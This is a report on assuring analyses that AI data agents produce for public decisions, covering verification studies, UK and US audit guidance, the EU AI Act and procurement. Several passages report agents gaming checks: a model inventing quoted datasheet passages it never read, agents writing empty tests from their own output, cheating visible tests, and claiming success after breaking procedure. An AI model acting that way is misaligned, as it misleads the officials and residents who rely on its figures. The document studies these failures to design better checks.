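The missed errors were in queries that followed the ontology's rules but did not match the user's question. In an invented example from the paper, a user asks who founded Dublin and the agent retrieves the people born there. People can be born in cities, so the query breaks no rule. The researchers also planted 245 faults that changed a query's meaning but kept its form, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks against the curators' ontology and the one from the data summary caught none of them.

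Their results also show why tests with planted faults can mislead. The simplest check, which flags any query that returns nothing, caught 79.2% of the planted faults that changed an answer, but only 2.5% of the agents' real wrong answers. Most of the planted faults made the query return nothing, while real mistakes nearly always produced plausible results.

A language model that read both the question and the query was better at catching changes in meaning, and it caught all 41 that it judged. But when the agents retried the answers it flagged, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Retries after a flag from the curators' ontology were safer, fixing 28% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiling 1% of the flagged correct ones.

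### Asking the agent to look for problems

Prompting the agent to look for problems takes less work than writing rules. Chen and Arifuzzaman, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested this approach in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. Their agent had to prepare data such as river flows, Chicago food inspections and a list of companies in the S&P 500 share index. Each dataset contained hazards, such as missing coverage or sources that disagreed. The researchers scored separately whether the agent prepared the data correctly and whether it mentioned the hazards.

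Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own and then in a loop where it planned the task, did it, verified the answer, and either corrected any fault or passed the task to a person. In the loop, the share of relevant hazards it mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. They conclude that much silent failure happens because nothing prompts the model to mention problems it can notice.

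However, verifying and retrying accounted for only 6% of the gain in score. Planning accounted for 57%. Another 48% came from fixing how the software read answers, which was needed because in 15% of the original runs the model had put an acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting. Tasks that got worse took away about 10%.

One reason may be that the verification step examined the submitted answer and the result of a format check, but not the data. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that general-purpose models for scoring each step of an analysis failed to detect silent errors, and that a scoring model did better when it could query the data.

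Agents also don't always fix the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their own work in 99.5% of cases, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But they missed many errors and fixed only 49% of those they correctly found.

In the UNLV tests, how often a model failed to mention a hazard depended heavily on the kind of hazard. Without the loop, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to mention a unit conversion in only one of 19 cases. But when a dataset's documentation described a different format from the one in the file, it failed to mention this in all 18 cases, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 18 of 19. The loop didn't help two weaker models. The scoring relied on keywords, and a model can mention a hazard without handling it correctly.

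### Right values from a faulty process

A check on the result can't detect an agent that reaches the right number in the wrong way. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) found such a case in a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from the datasheets of electronic components. A setting had disabled one model's tools, so it never opened a datasheet, but it still returned correct values and invented the passages it quoted as sources. The model passed the test because only the values were compared.

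A council could have the same problem if a model takes the city's population from its training data, because the figure will be correct only until the statistics office publishes a new one.

Ye and Lin wrote two rules that use only the log of tool calls. One flags runs in which the agent never navigated the document, and the other flags runs in which it navigated but never used the search or table tools that could confirm a value. The rules flagged none of 207 normal runs with correct values and all 50 runs in which the researchers had withheld the relevant tools.

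The perfect score on the planted faults is unsurprising, because the researchers had withheld exactly the tools that the rules check for. The rules can't detect when an agent uses its tools on the wrong document. In another test of 100 runs, the researchers made the tools return either nothing or text from a different datasheet. The agents gave an answer in eight runs. All eight answers were wrong, and six were copied accurately from the wrong datasheet.

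This kind of fault may be common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents broke the required procedure in 27 to 78% of the tasks reported as successes. The agents were not all analysing data, so the range doesn't apply directly to council memos.

Software can also require every claim to point to a result from the run, as *VeriGraph* (2026) proposes. This would block a population figure the agent recalled from memory, but it would accept Millfield's score of 21,000 because the agent calculated it.

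### Who writes the checks

An AI model can write validation checks quickly, but it may write too many for people to review. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) had models write rules for Great Expectations, a popular open-source tool for checking data. In one set of tests, the number of rules ranged from 193 to 15,035, depending on the model's input. Software can discard the rules that don't run, but people still have to judge whether the rest make sense.

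The quality of an ontology also varies with the model that writes it. When Orzechowski and colleagues had three models write ontologies from the same kind of summary, those from Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 10.3% of correct queries on average, compared with about 60% for those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

Models can most easily write rules about patterns they can see in the data. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) gives examples such as a rule requiring a column to contain whole numbers and no blanks. The table without Harbour would pass that rule. A rule that the table must cover four districts has to come from someone who knows how many there are, or from an official list. The publisher is often best placed to supply such a rule, and could release the expected number of rows, the valid codes and a few control totals with each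 file.

Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. A check that listed Connecticut's eight old counties would have rejected correct data after the state switched to nine planning regions. If an analyst responds to such a false alarm by turning the check off, it won't catch the next real error.

### Passing a check without fixing the analysis

An agent may find an easier way to pass a check than correcting its work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives the example of a user who wants the shortest walking route. A driving route can pass if the check covers only the points along the way.

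The risk is greater when the agent writes its own checks. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of empty check, including one in which the agent runs its code and pastes the output into the test as the expected answer. If an agent calculated a score of 21,000 for Millfield, such a test would compare the score with 21,000 and pass, even if the score were wrong. Other checks on the list test only that the program finished or that the output has the right number of lines.

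An agent can introduce an error that passes the checks without intending to deceive anyone. In the three-district example, the key check rejects the list of grants because C appears twice. The agent should then add C's grants of £90,000 and £60,000 together, but a common shortcut is to keep only the first row for each district, which also makes the keys unique. If the agent then uses a left join and records A's grant as zero, the table has the expected three districts and 80,000 people, but C appears to receive £3 a head instead of £5.

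One defence is to hide some checks from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025) studied programming agents that cheat on tests they can see. On clearly specified problems, no solution that cheated outright passed all the hidden tests, although the paper warns that such tests are not foolproof. A council could hide the total it paid in grants from the agent, then compare it with the agent's table. If the table added up to £190,000 but the council's accounts showed £250,000, the council would know to check the table.

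## Rules for analysis behind official decisions

Most rules on official analysis are older than data agents and apply to a figure whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent produced it. The main British guidance is for central government, and the main American documents are for federal agencies and government auditors. A city council deciding where to open a cooling centre can still use this guidance, though it wasn't written for city councils.

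### The UK's Aqua Book

The rail franchise error led to a review of the models used across the British government, and then to the first Aqua Book in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), requires every analysis to be checked by someone who didn't do it. Much of the rest is advice that a department can deviate from if it explains why.

The book names four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis, the analyst designs it and carries it out, the assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. On a small job one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

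The book doesn't assign a role to an AI agent. Each role needs an accountable person, so if an officer asks an agent to rank the districts and then reads its code, the sensible reading is that the officer is the analyst. Reading the code is then only the analyst's own check, and a colleague still has to act as assurer.

The assurer has to review the analyst's checks, add any others that seem necessary and report errors, but doesn't have to repeat the analysis. Some of these checks are verification, which tests whether the analysis meets its specification, and others are validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. The join that dropped Harbour should fail verification. A correct ranking by hot days alone could pass verification but fail validation, because it ignores who lives in each district.

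How much checking an analysis needs depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. A colleague's review may be enough for a simple, minor question, while a complex and costly one may need an external audit. New methods need more checking than familiar ones. If there isn't time to finish the checks, the analyst should say so in an assurance statement and list the known limitations.

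The book treats AI models as black boxes, whose workings are hard to see, and relies more on subject experts to check what they produce. Much of its specific advice, such as keeping back some data for testing, suits models that make predictions. This advice fits a data agent less well, because an assurer who can't see how the language model works can still read the code it wrote, if the council has kept the execution trace.

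A checking process doesn't guarantee a right answer. The UK's Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its own quality assurance missed. The department then published an independent review of what had gone wrong.

### How US auditors judge data

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) explains how auditors should decide whether to rely on someone else's data. Naming the source is not enough, even for official statistics, because a national survey of workers, for example, may include too few Asian police officers to estimate their share of the force.

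Auditors have to assess any data that materially supports a finding. They interview the people who run the database, read its documentation and test the data for problems such as missing or duplicate records. If extracting the data was complex, they may also request the code or queries used.

Auditors can also compare a sample of records with the original documents. Tracing database entries back to the documents reveals entries that are wrong or don't belong, but to find records that never reached the database, auditors have to start from the documents. In the cooling-centre example, an auditor who traced the three ranked districts back to the source files would find nothing wrong, while one who started from the statistics office's list of districts would discover that Harbour was missing.

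When auditors combine datasets, they have to compare the periods, places, definitions and units, and consider how many records failed to match or matched wrongly. GAO warns that errors that are acceptable in each dataset alone can become unacceptable when the datasets are combined. If 3% of the rows in each of three tables are wrong, and the errors are independent, about 8.7% of the joined rows (1 − 0.97³) contain at least one error.

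The auditors then reach one of three verdicts: the data are sufficiently reliable for the audit's purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. The third would also suit an agent's memo, because it covers data that nobody could check properly, even if nobody has found a fault.

The person who requested the audit may still want a number, but the audit team decides which data to use. Many councils lack this separation, and the officer who needs the memo by a deadline may also decide whether the data are good enough.

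### What publishers owe and what users owe

The US Information Quality Act of 2000 puts duties on federal agencies that publish information, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the act. In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019), OMB tells agencies to document each dataset well enough for outsiders to judge whether it suits their purpose. When several agencies contribute to one published product, each is responsible for its own part. By the same logic, someone who joins two agencies' tables is responsible for the join.

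Agencies must meet a higher standard for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important policies or private decisions. They must describe the data and methods in enough detail for a qualified outsider to reproduce the analysis. If they used specialised code, they should publish it where law and policy allow. The standard also applies when an agency uses a company's or academic's analysis to support a rule.

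The memo explicitly includes AI. An agency that uses a data agent would have to publish the code the agent ran to meet the standard, because the same request can produce different code next time. Even then, the rule would make it possible to reproduce the analysis but wouldn't require anyone to try.

Mendoza and colleagues describe two newer guidance documents on preparing data for AI systems as well as people. The US Commerce Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data*, from January 2025, advises publishers to organise data and documentation so that AI systems can interpret them. *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, recommends that agencies modernise access to their data and suggests MCP servers as one way to do so.

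Some data owners may object that their data were never meant for chatbots and that a server would encourage misuse. Mendoza and colleagues reply that people already use chatbots this way, citing the 12 million visits ChatGPT sent to federal websites in August 2025. That is a good argument for providing a server, but their pilot showed that an agent can misuse a server's tools on questions the tools don't cover.

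Good documentation doesn't remove the user's duty to check. For some of the faults described earlier, the work could be divided like this:

| Fault | Publisher's part | User's part |
|---|---|---|
| A district's area code changes | Publish a list of old and new codes | Count unmatched rows in both tables |
| A file holds an original figure and its revision | Mark which one replaces the other | Look for repeated records before adding |
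| An estimate is too uncertain for a ranking | Publish the margin of error beside it | Compare the margin with the gap between districts |
| The source contains a typing error | Correct it and announce the correction | Compare the figure with an independent one |

### Whether the EU AI Act covers evidence preparation

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, policing and deciding whether a person qualifies for public benefits. Under the text adopted in 2024, a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for someone else's assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as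 finances, behaviour or movements.

Some agents that prepare evidence would therefore be high-risk and others would not. The cooling-centre ranking compares districts rather than people and isn't on the list, so it would not be high-risk, however much money depended on it. An agent that sorted benefit applications by date for an official to assess would probably qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks. But an agent that compared benefit claimants with airline records, as the UK's tax authority did without an agent, would very likely be profiling them. If so, it would be high-risk in an EU country even if an official made every decision.

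The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the duties on systems with uses listed in Annex III. The whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

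The amendment mainly changed deadlines and kept the risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive.

Once the duties apply, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. None of this requires them to recompute a result, so an official could do all of it with a table of several hundred areas and still not notice that a join had dropped one. The Act's human oversight article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list.

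### What a buyer can demand

Under the Government Analysis Function's guidance, a British department that hires a consultancy remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements, even if the contractor acts as analyst, assurer and approver. A contractor's own sign-off, such as the one Deloitte describes, therefore isn't enough.

To check the work, the department may need the contractor's files, and the safest way to get them is to require them in the contract. A council could demand:

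- the original data files, with their release dates;
- the code or spreadsheets, in a form that runs;
- the number of rows before and after every join;
- a list of the steps in which the contractor used AI, and who checked each one;
- correction of errors at the contractor's expense.

The contractor may object that some of this is confidential. A contract could let an independent reviewer inspect the full files without publishing them. This would be similar to the tiered access OMB recommends for federal data, which gives different users versions with different levels of detail.

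Two governments found in 2026 that general statements about AI use aren't very helpful. Deloitte's statements in Western Australia and Wellington didn't show whether AI had contributed to the wrong total or the double-counted staff. A more useful disclosure would be "an agent merged the staff and vacancy lists, and a named consultant compared the total with the payroll".

The EU's AI Act also has a disclosure rule, but with a broad exemption. In the 2024 text, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A memo that an officer has read and signed would usually qualify for this exemption, even if the officer missed its errors.

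### How to contest a wrong figure

Under the Information Quality Act, an affected person or company can ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. OMB gives agencies 120 days to reply, unless the requester agrees to wait longer. It tells them to answer each point about the data without arguing over policy. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to staff who had no part in the first decision.

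The agency doesn't have to change anything. The Department of Education's *Information Quality Guidelines*, for example, let the department reject a request that seems unjustified or made in bad faith. The process also excludes press releases and information limited to legal decisions about individual cases. It covers only federal agencies, so Harbour's residents couldn't use it against their city.

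Few people have requested corrections under the Information Quality Act. Agencies received 85 substantive requests in fiscal years 2003 and 2004 and initially denied 45 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information Quality Act*. GAO (2006) found that agencies took from a month to more than two years to resolve requests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists none from 2003 to 2022.

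OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository* also mentions 24,433 revisions to flood insurance maps, which OMB left out of its early totals because they weren't made under the Act. One reason this number is so much larger than 85 may be that a flood map can raise the cost of insuring a house, and the owner can see whether the house stands on a hill. Someone affected by a ranking of districts usually has less reason to check it and no easy way to do so.

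People who lose money or services because of bad data may be able to sue. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued the state of Idaho over cuts to their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state had calculated the budgets with a formula that it at first refused to release, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit revealed that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it gathered to build the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

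The plaintiffs could bring that case because they had seen their own budgets fall, and obtaining the formula let them win. A bill that the US House of Representatives has passed would make such information easier to obtain in disputes over federal rules. Agencies would have to publish the critical factual information behind each new rule as open data, according to the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access*.

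### Proportionate checks or compulsory reproduction

The Aqua Book lets officials decide how much checking each analysis needs. The alternative is to require someone independent to reproduce every analysis behind an official decision.

The main objection to compulsory reproduction is its cost, especially for small municipalities. If a hypothetical town produces 40 analyses a year and each takes three days to reproduce, the work takes 120 days, more than half of one person's working year. The town's only analyst can't check her own work, so the town would have to hire someone, at £400 a day or £48,000 a year. Reproducing only the six most important analyses would cost £7,200.

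The same figures give a rough test of when a reproduction is worth its £1,200. If an analysis has a 10% chance of a serious error, and a reproduction would find 60% of such errors, the reproduction would prevent a serious error 6% of the time. It therefore pays for itself if the average serious error costs more than £20,000 (1,200 / 0.06). A cooling centre in the wrong district could easily cost that much, but a slightly wrong figure for library visits probably wouldn't.

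This approach is weak because someone has to estimate the risk before anyone has looked for errors. People are bad at this, as Panko's students were when they judged their own spreadsheets. An officer with a deadline also has a reason to rate an analysis as low-risk. A minor figure can become important if other people reuse it. GAO advises auditors to consider whether others are likely to quote a number widely, but an officer can't always predict this.

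A compulsory rule removes that judgment, but it could easily become a formality. If the rule is badly written, a town could satisfy it by running the same script twice. Even an independent reproduction can't catch an error in a source that both analyses use.

A second agent can repeat an analysis in minutes, so the town could have agents repeat all 40 analyses and have people reproduce only the most important ones. A person would still have to investigate any disagreement, and two agents may make the same misreading.

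It should also have a person reproduce a few of the low-risk analyses, chosen at random, to test whether those ratings are right. A small team at HMRC, the UK's tax authority, does something similar, reviewing a sample of the department's most important models. A small town would learn slowly from its own sample. If 10% of its low-risk analyses contained a serious error, a random four would include at least one only about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). If ten similar towns each contributed four, the combined sample would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one. The towns could also check each other's work, which would give the town with one analyst an independent assurer.
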